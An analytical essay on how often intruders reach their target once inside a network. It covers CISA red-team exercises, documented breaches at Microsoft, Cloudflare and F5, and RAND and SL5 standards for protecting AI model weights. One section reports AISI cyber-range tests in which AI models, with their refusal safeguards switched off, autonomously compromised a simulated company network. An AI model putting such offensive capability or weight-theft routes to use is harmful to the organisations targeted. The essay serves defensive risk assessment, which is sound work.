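The answer depends heavily on the starting access. Suppose nine breaches in ten begin on an ordinary employee's laptop, from which an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the key, and the rest begin on an administrator's laptop, from which the chance is 60 per cent. P(L|B) is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 10.5 per cent. Testers who always start from an ordinary employee's laptop would estimate it at 5 per cent, however often they repeated the exercise.

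In practice, companies can't repeat an exercise many times. Each exercise produces a yes or a no, and the company then fixes the weaknesses the testers found, so the next team faces a different network. Most companies want the list of weaknesses more than they want a probability.

### What CISA's red team reached

CISA's red team tests infrastructure operators and government agencies, and CISA has published detailed accounts of several exercises. The team usually finds its own way in, so most of these exercises did not start by assuming a breach. But the team got in every time, so what it did next is evidence about P(L|B). CISA calls the most important targets "sensitive business systems".

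In 2022 CISA's red team tested a large infrastructure operator with several sites, at the operator's request. CISA (2023) reports that the team moved between the sites and reached machines next to the sensitive systems, but didn't get into either of the two systems it was targeting. Multifactor authentication kept it out of one, and it ran out of time before it could carry out a workable plan for the other.

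The first of those failures is good evidence for containment, because one control stopped skilled intruders who were already deep inside the network. The second is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the team ran out of time. The operator's detection deserves little credit for either failure. The operator had what CISA called a mature cyber posture, but it noticed nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

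The next test, which CISA ran on a civilian federal agency in 2023 without notice, was meant to resemble an attack by a foreign state. It lasted about eight months, and for the last three CISA worked openly with the agency's defenders. The first machines that CISA's team took over gave it no way into the agency's Windows network. According to CISA (2024), the team then found a second route in, which led to control of the whole Windows domain. That is a breach of tier 0 in Microsoft's scheme.

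A federal agency didn't notice a CISA red team's intrusion for five months. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* lists weaknesses including poor firewalls, too few divisions within the network and too much trust between systems. A barrier contained the first intrusion but didn't protect the agency, because nobody spotted the team and it could try again. This case fits the argument that attackers will get what they want because they can keep trying.

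CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test of another infrastructure organisation, again at the organisation's request. The team took over the domain and several sensitive systems. This time the defenders saw early signs of the intrusion but didn't act on them promptly.

### Two organisations under the same attack

CISA published the most informative of its exercises in August 2026. The team attacked a government services body and a water and wastewater utility at the same time with nearly identical methods, so differences in the results probably reflect the defenders more than the attackers.

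Nobody at the government body responded. Thousands of false alarms had hidden the real ones, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed (IntelFusions, *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did*, 2026). One organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards (Paganini, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, 2026).

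The water utility's staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. According to GRC Report, this forced CISA to switch to an assumed-breach exercise, in which its red team continued from inside the network. The defenders also caught some of the team's later activity, but the team eventually gained full control and reached sensitive systems in both organisations, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

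*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reported the difference in detection, but its headline could leave readers thinking the utility had won overall, when it had succeeded only in the first stage. A real attacker would have lost those machines and had to break in again, whereas CISA's team could continue because the exercise gave it the access it needed.

| Organisation | How the team got inside | What it reached | What defenders noticed |
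|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | Found its own way | Machines near two sensitive systems, but neither target | Nothing |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Found two separate routes | The whole Windows domain | Nothing for five months |
| Infrastructure organisation, reported in November 2024 | Found its own way | The domain and several sensitive systems | Early signs, with no prompt response |
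| Government services body, reported in 2026 | Found its own way | The domain and sensitive systems | No response to any alert |
| Water utility, reported in 2026 | Found its own way, then continued under assumed breach | The domain and sensitive systems | The first access and some later activity |

The utility's result is easier to interpret if we separate the chance that an intruder gets through the first few minutes from the chance that the intruder then takes control. Suppose staff stop 80 per cent of intrusions within minutes, and the other 20 per cent always end with the intruder in control. In an assumed-breach exercise that skips those first minutes, the intruder would always win. The chance of loss from a single intrusion is 20 per cent, but it rises to 89 per cent if an attacker can make ten independent attempts. Even very good detection may therefore not protect an organisation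 whose internal barriers are weak.

CISA's results support the forecast better than any of the official texts do. At three of the four organisations with named sensitive systems, the team got into those systems. But CISA didn't choose the four at random, and even if it had, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. Reaching a system also isn't the same as copying a particular file from it, though an intruder who controls the domain can often do both.

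Another reason not to apply the rate to a network designed around "assume breach" is that the federal agency's network had few internal divisions, and its systems trusted each other too readily. Engineers who follow the rule try to remove these faults, so an intruder's success there is evidence of what happens when an organisation doesn't follow it. Someone who believes the forecast can reply that CISA and the NSA had been giving this advice for years, and that if a federal agency under a presidential order hadn't managed to follow it, other organisations may not either.

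### Scores for zero trust networks

A fairer test of the rule would put intruders into a network that follows it. The US Navy's Flank Speed, a cloud service for email and shared documents, is the Defense Department's best-known example of zero trust. Microsoft, whose software it runs on, reported that Flank Speed completed 151 of the 152 activities in the department's zero trust strategy, the same list that the NSA's guidelines follow.

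This is an impressive score for controls in place, but it can't be converted into P(L|B). The score counts every activity equally, but an intruder might need only the missing one, or might get around all 152 by taking over an account that is allowed to open the target. To estimate P(L|B) for Flank Speed, testers would have to start with an account such as a sailor's, try to reach a file the sailor isn't allowed to open, and report how often they succeeded.

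### An AI attacker on a simulated network

Human testers are expensive, so an organisation rarely gets enough attempts to calculate a success rate. AI models can attack the same network many times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs such attacks on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of machines and services. The model gets a goal and must plan the attack, carry out a long series of steps and recover from mistakes without human help.

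AISI says its ranges start when an attacker first gets access to the network, so the results bear mainly on P(L|B). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small and weakly defended company. In AISI's tests, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The designers had deliberately left a route for the model to find.

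They left no such route in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

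*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

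If the 12 runs were independent, a true success rate below about 78 per cent would produce 12 successes in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. P(L|B) is therefore high for this network, against this model and in these conditions. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they provide only one observation of a well-designed company, and a different design might have stopped every run.

Several of the conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, so the result doesn't apply to someone using the public version. That limitation matters less for a state that has its own model of similar ability or has stolen one.

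AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models still had no login credentials, but in effect began from a position of assumed compromise. This is a serious flaw in a test of breaking in, but much less of one in an estimate of P(L|B), since the attacker is supposed to start with a foothold. An intruder with an employee's password would in some ways have started with more. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also suggests that the extra access wasn't enough by itself.

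AISI plans to separate the two questions in the next version by using one starting point outside the network and another inside it. Comparing results from the two starting points would show how much of the difficulty comes from getting into the network.

### What the missing defenders could change

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff to watch for intruders and respond, so the models did not need to avoid notice. A run that tries a hundred things in an afternoon may succeed quickly on an unwatched network but set off an alarm within minutes on one with a security team like the water utility's. To avoid that, the model might have to work more slowly or give up some of its methods, and AISI's test did not measure how well it would then do.

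These times limit how slowly defenders can respond. A team that reads its alerts once a day would often be too late against an attacker whose median time is 15.4 hours. The water utility's 20 minutes would be fast enough if the intrusion triggered an alert and isolating a machine removed the attacker. At the government services body, real alerts went unread among thousands of false ones, so even an AI attacker that triggered many alerts might have finished undisturbed.

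The simulated network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. That gives an intruder fewer ways to move but also less to search. One range isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, because better instructions or more time could only reveal more of them. But the success rate may not be a floor for P(L|B) in real companies, where a security team might stop attacks that succeeded in the simulation.

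Another evaluation found clearer limits. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

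The two findings are compatible because an intruder in a company network can look for the weakest connection among many machines and accounts, but has far fewer options against a single hardened device. This gives the owner of one valuable asset a reason to put as few machines as possible between that asset and the rest of the world, and to harden those few thoroughly.

Estimates of P(L|B) for an unwatched network of ordinary size should now be close to 1 if the attacker has a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, even if competent people designed the network. Estimates for networks with active defenders should also rise, but this test can't show by how much. The main reason is the low price of each attempt. A hundred attempts at $168 each cost about $17,000, so an attacker no longer needs a large staff of specialists to be persistent.

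The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that P(L|B) can go out of date quickly. On the same network, the success rate rose from zero to 100 per cent across three models released within about four months of each other. A company that passed a red-team exercise in 2024 learned only how it stood against the attackers of that year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the calculation of risk for all organisations.

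### Why a real attacker might do better or worse

Testers have a deadline and have to obey the law. They can't bribe an administrator, threaten an employee's family or secretly sabotage a supplier's product, but a foreign intelligence service might do all three. In the 2022 exercise, the testers may have failed to compromise the second sensitive system only because they ran out of time.

Suppose testers have a 30 per cent chance of reaching the signing key in three months. If an intruder had the same chance in every three-month period, they would have a 94 per cent chance of reaching it within two years. But the defenders would also have longer to find the intruder. If in each period they have a 35 per cent chance of removing the intruder first, and the intruder can't return, the chance of losing the key falls to about 46 per cent. The company can't tell these cases apart from a three-month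 exercise unless it also records how often the defenders would have caught the testers.

Other features of the exercises make attackers look more successful than they would be. Testers who trigger an alarm may get permission to continue, as at the water utility, whereas a spy who triggers one may lose months of work, along with tools that defenders everywhere will then recognise. A state may also call off an attack because discovery would cause a diplomatic crisis, which testers don't have to worry about. In an assumed-breach exercise, testers also start with access that a real attacker might never get.

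The choice of what to test and publish can bias the results in either direction. Most of the organisations in CISA's advisories asked for the exercise. They may have taken security more seriously than others, or they may have suspected something was wrong. CISA publishes these accounts so that others can learn from them, and a team that reaches every system provides more lessons than one that is stopped on the first day. A private company has the opposite incentive, because it can advertise a test it passed and keep quiet about one it failed.

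AISI avoided part of this problem by reporting the model that failed along with the two that succeeded, although it tested them on a network it had built itself. Real organisations may soon have fewer chances to test their defences. CISA is ending six of the free security assessments it offers infrastructure operators, partly because of its workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026).

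## What intruders took once they were inside

Real intrusions test "assume breach" in a way that red teams can't, because real intruders don't have to stop when an exercise ends. For each intrusion, it helps to ask which asset mattered most, whether the intruders got it, and which barrier held or failed. Microsoft is the obvious first case, because it dates its use of the rule to 2009 and later lost one of its most valuable keys.

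| Victim | How the intruders got in | What they took or read | What they are not known to have reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 (Storm-0558) | Unknown | A key for signing logins, and email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Data in Microsoft's other cloud services |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 (Midnight Blizzard) | A guessed password on an old test account | Staff email, then some source code | Customer-facing systems |
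| Cloudflare, 2023 | Credentials stolen from a supplier | Internal documents, and probably 76 stores of source code | Customer data, encryption keys and the global network |
| F5, 2025 | Not public | Part of a product's source code and details of unfixed flaws | The systems that build and release its software |

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group read the email of the US Commerce Secretary, the American ambassador to China and hundreds of other people. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to study major incidents.

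The group used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When somebody logs in to a Microsoft email account, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the person to the mail server. The server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can sign a token in another person's name, so the group didn't need the Commerce Secretary's password or phone, or to move through her department's network.

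The key was for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, and should not have opened government mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces this failure to developers who wrongly assumed that a software library checked which kind of account a key was for, so the mail system accepted business-account tokens signed with a consumer key.

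The key was also past its planned retirement date of March 2021. Microsoft staff replaced consumer keys by hand at the time, and they stopped entirely that year after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn staff that an old key still worked.

With the key and the flaw together, the group could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It opened relatively few, and Microsoft believes it held back partly to avoid detection. No barrier protected the mailboxes it left alone, so they are not evidence of containment.

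The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written an alert, known as Big Yellow Taxi, for unusual access to mailboxes. It relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The alert went off in mid-June, about a month after the first known access. It had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway.

Microsoft cancelled the key in late June. Almost immediately, the group began sending phishing messages to try to get back into the same mailboxes. Someone who expects determined attackers to succeed would predict that they would keep trying after losing one route.

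Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. In September 2023 it said the group had probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft thought staff had moved the dump from an isolated network to the corporate one, where Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account in 2021.

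But Microsoft never found a crash dump that contained the key, and had no logs showing the theft. It corrected its public account in March 2024, after the Board repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that someone's mistake let the key out and the group found it through the engineer's account.

Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before Microsoft bought the company where the engineer worked. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials. If its hypothesis is right, the intruders used those credentials to get onto its network and reach the key.

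### Whether Microsoft followed its own rule

Microsoft applied "assume breach" to its corporate network, where attackers can easily trick staff who read email and browse the web. It cites the rule as one reason why "key material should not leave our production environment". That policy protects the key only if nobody makes a mistake and nobody breaks into the production environment itself.

An engineer who assumed that a thief already had the key would have wanted further protection. If Microsoft had replaced its keys every month, a key stolen in 2021 would have been useless by 2023. Using separate keys for separate customers would have limited what a thief could open with any one key. Microsoft could also have recorded every token it issued and rejected any that weren't in the record, which would have exposed the forgeries.

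The Cyber Safety Review Board found each of these measures in use at one or more major cloud providers. Google, for example, records as many of its login credentials as possible in a database when it issues them, and replaces keys automatically where it can. It redesigned its identity system after Operation Aurora, which investigators have linked to the same group. The Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred".

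On this evidence, Microsoft hadn't applied the rule to the key. Anyone can give that explanation after any theft, though, and if we always accept it, no theft can be evidence against the rule. The explanation is more convincing here because the missing controls were specific and other companies had them. But the Board did not report that Storm-0558 had attacked those companies' newer systems and failed, so we are still inferring that the controls would have stopped this group.

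People who expect attackers to get what they want can reasonably point to Microsoft. It had full-time red and blue teams and had written much of the advice that other companies follow, yet it left in place an old key that could open mailboxes around the world. A less experienced company's promise to "assume breach" is therefore little reassurance about its own keys. This is a reason to put the probability of loss after a breach fairly high for organisations that profess the rule, because they may apply it badly, but the rule itself doesn't imply that loss is likely.

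### Midnight Blizzard and the old test account

Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into Microsoft's systems in late November 2023, while the Board was still reviewing the first intrusion.

Microsoft says the group tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being locked out. The group sent the attempts through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary traffic. One password worked on an old test account that didn't require multifactor authentication.

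From there the group took over an old test application with high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to grant its own programs permission to read staff mailboxes. In its 2014 paper on stolen credentials, Microsoft had told administrators to remove forgotten connections like the one between the test and corporate systems.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft (2024) said the intruders had taken emails and attachments from a very small percentage of staff accounts, including those of senior leaders and security employees. The intruders had first searched for information about themselves. At that point, Microsoft had found no evidence that they had reached source code, customers' systems or AI systems.

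In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to try to gain further access, and had reached some source code and internal systems. Some parts of the attack, such as password guessing, had increased as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft had still found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

An announcement that intruders didn't reach an asset may therefore be premature, because what they have already stolen can help them reach it later. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* says that the group was also trying to enter customers' systems with login details from their emails, and that the stolen emails included correspondence with federal agencies. CISA told affected agencies to deal immediately with any credentials they knew or suspected the group had, and to finish analysing the stolen correspondence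 by 30 April 2024.

Midnight Blizzard may well have achieved its first aim, which was to learn what Microsoft knew about it, because it had access to the mailboxes of people likely to know. There is no public evidence that it gained control of Microsoft's cloud, if it wanted that too.

Microsoft hadn't applied its own standards to the test system. It says that if the same team set up the system today, mandatory policy would require a second proof of identity. After the intrusion, it promised to apply current standards to its old systems even where this disrupted the business, which suggests that it had left them alone partly for convenience.

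### What Microsoft changed

In September 2024, Microsoft moved the keys that sign its login tokens into hardware security modules and automated their replacement, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). These changes follow two of the Board's recommendations. Microsoft also began moving the machines that do the signing to "confidential" computing, which protects data in memory while a program is using it. By November 2025, it had moved about 95 per cent of the machines that sign for business accounts.

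The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Charlie Bell, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying the improvements help against the methods "that we suspect the actor used". Bell said "suspect" because Microsoft still didn't know how the thieves got the key, so it can't be sure it closed the route they used.

The company has also tried to remove the weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard exploited. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), it has removed 1.4 million unused applications, and 99.97 per cent of its user-device pairs now have a phishing-resistant login method. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress.

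Joyce (2024), who sat on the Board that had criticised Microsoft, credits the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with "significant effort" to deal with outdated technology. But the figures come from Microsoft and count protections rather than thefts prevented. The remaining 0.03 per cent could matter more than the rest, because Midnight Blizzard needed only one weak account and one forgotten application.

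Fixes may not last either. In *Building security that lasts*, Russinovich admits that after rapid early progress at Microsoft, configuration mistakes and old problems began to reappear in new projects. Sometimes nobody was clearly responsible for keeping a fix in place. Microsoft now enforces more of its rules automatically and ties executives' pay to security results. Russinovich reports that by February 2025 the newer improvements had held for months, a short time compared with the years the 2016 key stayed valid.

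### What Cloudflare's intruder reached

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, fared better when it was attacked in November 2023. It believes a state was behind the attack and wanted lasting, widespread access to its global network. The intruder got into the company but did not reach that network.

The attack began in October 2023, when intruders broke into Okta, Cloudflare's login provider, and stole Cloudflare credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to replace all of them but missed four out of thousands because staff wrongly believed those four were unused.

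The intruder started testing the credentials on 14 November. Cloudflare's own login service and its customer dashboard rejected them. The intruder used one credential to get into an Amazon cloud environment, but Cloudflare had separated this from its global network and kept no customer data there. The next day, the intruder used two others to get into the company's internal wiki and bug tracker.

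The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and read 202 of its 194,100 pages. It also read 36 of about two million bug reports, including some about Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. On 22 November it installed a remote-control tool on the server that ran these systems, and over the next day it looked at 120 of the company's 11,904 source code repositories.

The intruder copied 76 of Cloudflare's source code repositories to the company's Atlassian server. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the copies had left the company, so it treated them as stolen. Most were about how Cloudflare runs its network, manages identities and makes backups, information that would be useful for planning another attack.

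The intruder also tried to enter a console server at a new data centre in São Paulo. An access rule that should have prevented the attempt wasn't in force, but the server still refused the connection. Prince and colleagues report that attempts on several other systems also failed, and they credit access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys for this. They found no evidence that the intruder reached customer databases, encryption keys, AI models or the global network.

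This is good evidence for containment, because the intruder had working credentials and several days to use them, and other barriers stopped it from going further. Cloudflare sells zero trust products, so it has an interest in describing the incident this way. But it also published its mistakes, and the security firm CrowdStrike independently assessed the incident and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

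The defence also depended on detection. On 23 November, the intruder added a stolen account to a group of administrators, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert. By then the intruder had been reading internal documents for eight days, and its last known activity came almost 19 hours after the alert. With another month, it might have found a way to use what it had learned.

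Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in its global network with a clean copy of its software. It also replaced the equipment in São Paulo, although the manufacturers had found nothing wrong with it. A company that wants to be confident it has removed an intruder may have to do something similar, and many couldn't afford to.

Whether this counts as a success depends on how valuable the asset is to its owner. Cloudflare doesn't consider its source code especially valuable and has published much of it. A company whose main product was secret code would have had to treat the same 76 copies as a serious loss.

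Cloudflare did lose data in 2025. The internal barriers that had helped it in 2023 didn't protect the records of customers' support requests, which it kept with an outside service, Salesforce. According to Cloudflare, an attacker used another supplier's connection to Salesforce to take the text of those requests, and took data from hundreds of other companies in the same way. Cloudflare did not link the attacker to a state.

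### Source code stolen from F5

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products manage traffic to other organisations' websites and applications. In October 2025 it disclosed that state-backed hackers had kept long-term access to some of its systems, an intrusion it had learned of in August. The hackers downloaded part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix.

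The source code was therefore at least partly an asset loss. F5 found no evidence that the intruders altered the code or the systems that build and release its software, and two outside security firms that reviewed them agreed. Tampering with an update could have given the intruders a way into F5's customers, as in the NSA's third scenario. But F5 didn't say whether the intruders tried to tamper with one, so it isn't clear that any barrier stopped them.

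Developers have to read source code, so an intruder who takes over a developer's account may be able to copy it with no further privileges. Changing an official release usually requires getting past additional checks. After the same breach, code theft can therefore be much more likely than a tampered release, even when the code and the release are kept close together.

### What the yearly figures count

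Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes the best-known figures on how long intruders stay hidden. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that its consultants spent working on targeted attacks in 2025. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Detection is still much faster than in 2015, when the median was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel.

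Spies spent a median of 122 days inside a network in 2025, which is plenty of time to look for a particular file. This is the more relevant figure for an organisation worried about a foreign intelligence service.

The overall median is low partly because some criminals want to be noticed. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases the attackers told the victim about the intrusion, usually a sign that they wanted money. Victims of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, most often found out this way. Victims discovered 52 per cent of all intrusions themselves and heard about the other 34 per cent from a third party.

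Companies that found the intruder themselves took a median of nine days, compared with 25 for those told by outsiders, according to longform.social. Good monitoring probably explains some of the difference, but outsiders may also tend to find the quieter intruders that a company has missed.

Some attacks leave little time to respond. Many criminal groups specialise in breaking in, then pass their access to another group that steals or locks the data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that waits to see whether a minor intrusion becomes serious may already be dealing with the second group.

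According to longform.social, investigators saw data theft in 40 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2025 and 37 per cent in 2024. Of the figures here, these are the closest to the probability of loss once an attacker is inside, but they count theft of any data, not just the most important asset. An attacker may also have succeeded without stealing data, since a ransomware group can make money just by locking files.

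Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) uses a larger sample, drawn from many contributing organisations. It covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries. More than 22,000 of these incidents, or about 71 per cent, were confirmed data breaches, compared with 55 per cent in the previous edition. The incidents occurred between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

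Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data is confirmed. The proportion of incidents counted as breaches can therefore rise when contributors supply fewer minor incidents or investigators confirm more thefts, even if intruders succeed no more often than before. The increase alone does not establish that intruders became much more successful in a year.

### Why the records don't give a general theft rate

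Companies rarely publish accounts of intruders they stopped. If a security team removes an intruder from a salesperson's laptop within an hour, it has little reason to call in Mandiant or issue a statement. Cloudflare's report is unusual, and even Cloudflare had lost enough that staying silent would have been awkward. With so few of these cases published, intruders look more successful in the records than they are.

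Unnoticed thefts have the opposite effect, because a survey of known intrusions either omits them or counts them as breaches with no loss. Microsoft learned that Storm-0558 had its key only because the group used the key on Microsoft's own mail servers, where the forged tokens left traces. A spy who steals a design or a research file can study it at home, and the owner may never find out.

Missing logs make it even harder to establish what intruders took. Mandiant says that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives them continued access, stayed for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90. Investigators then can't determine how the intruders got in or everything they took. Some intruders also delete logs. When logs are missing, finding no evidence of theft is a much weaker reason to believe nothing was taken than it would be at a company with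 complete records.

An invented example shows how badly a caseload can mislead. Suppose 1,000 organisations suffer an intrusion, and outside investigators see 100 of them.

| | If intruders usually fail | If intruders usually succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that end in theft of the main asset | 100 | 700 |
| Thefts that investigators see | 40 | 40 |
| Other intrusions that investigators see | 60 | 60 |
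| Theft rate among the investigators' cases | 40% | 40% |
| True theft rate | 10% | 70% |

In the first column, victims notice many of the thefts and ask for help, but deal with most failed intrusions themselves. In the second, most thefts go unnoticed, so nobody investigates them. Investigators see the same 40 per cent in both columns, and they couldn't find out which column they were in by investigating more cases chosen the same way.

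Mandiant's cases also include both criminals who will take whatever they can sell and spies who want one particular document. Some victims had good internal barriers and others had almost none. Even a perfectly accurate average over all these cases would be a poor estimate for a determined state attacking one well-defended asset.

A better sample would begin with intrusions instead of losses. For example, a regulator could ask every bank to name its most valuable asset in advance, report every confirmed intrusion, and later say whether the intruder reached that asset. The results would include intrusions that banks now handle quietly, but would still leave out thefts that nobody noticed.

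## What the rule implies for AI model weights

In April 2024 the NSA applied "assume breach" to AI systems in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance with CISA, the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies repeat the NSA's strongest wording from 2021 and tell organisations to adopt a zero trust mindset, which "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred".

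They don't conclude that thieves will get the model weights. They recommend keeping weights in an isolated part of the network, storing the encryption keys in separate hardware, and requiring two people for privileged access. They also want to harden the software through which people and programs use the weights, so that stealing them takes more effort. That is a modest aim, because an attacker willing to make the effort might still succeed.

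The agencies ask each organisation to consider its own threats, and don't specify which attackers these measures should stop. They were writing for organisations that run models built by somebody else. Protecting the weights is harder for the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, because its researchers need to change the weights as well as run them.

### RAND's five security levels

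*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 methods of attack, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. It estimates which of five classes of attacker could use each method, then sets out five security levels that describe what a developer would need to resist each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
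|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps on outgoing data, and four independent layers |
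| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority a state gives an operation. The top states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 covers, whereas SL5 covers the handful they give the highest priority. No level guarantees that an attack will fail. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

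RAND introduces its own version of "assume breach" at SL3, where developers "must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities". The attacker may be an employee, know of an unreported software flaw, or have studied the system for longer than its builders. The higher levels therefore require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail completely. Testers attack each layer separately and count the whole system as failed if any layer fails. An access rule and an alarm that both depend on one administrator's account wouldn't qualify as two layers.

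The report also contains some of the best evidence for pessimism. In mid-2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. So no developer at the time could plausibly claim that it could stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND based this judgment on the defences available in 2024, when some of the necessary equipment and methods didn't yet exist, so it doesn't follow from assuming breach.

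The experts disagreed widely about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Either group could accept "assume breach", since they disagree about what happens after the intruder gets in.

### The draft standard for SL5

Two years later, engineers were still working out how to build an SL5 system. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard, and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as suitable buildings and chips.

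Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1bn, and several years for one operation. The attacker can also use access that a state has built up over decades. They aim for a system that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation, wording about as cautious as RAND's definition.

The draft puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that can use the weights directly. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers do most of their other work outside the enclaves, so an intruder who takes over a researcher's machine has to cross another boundary to reach the weights.

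A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't isolate it this thoroughly. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. Such a developer would have more to protect and would be freer to isolate the model.

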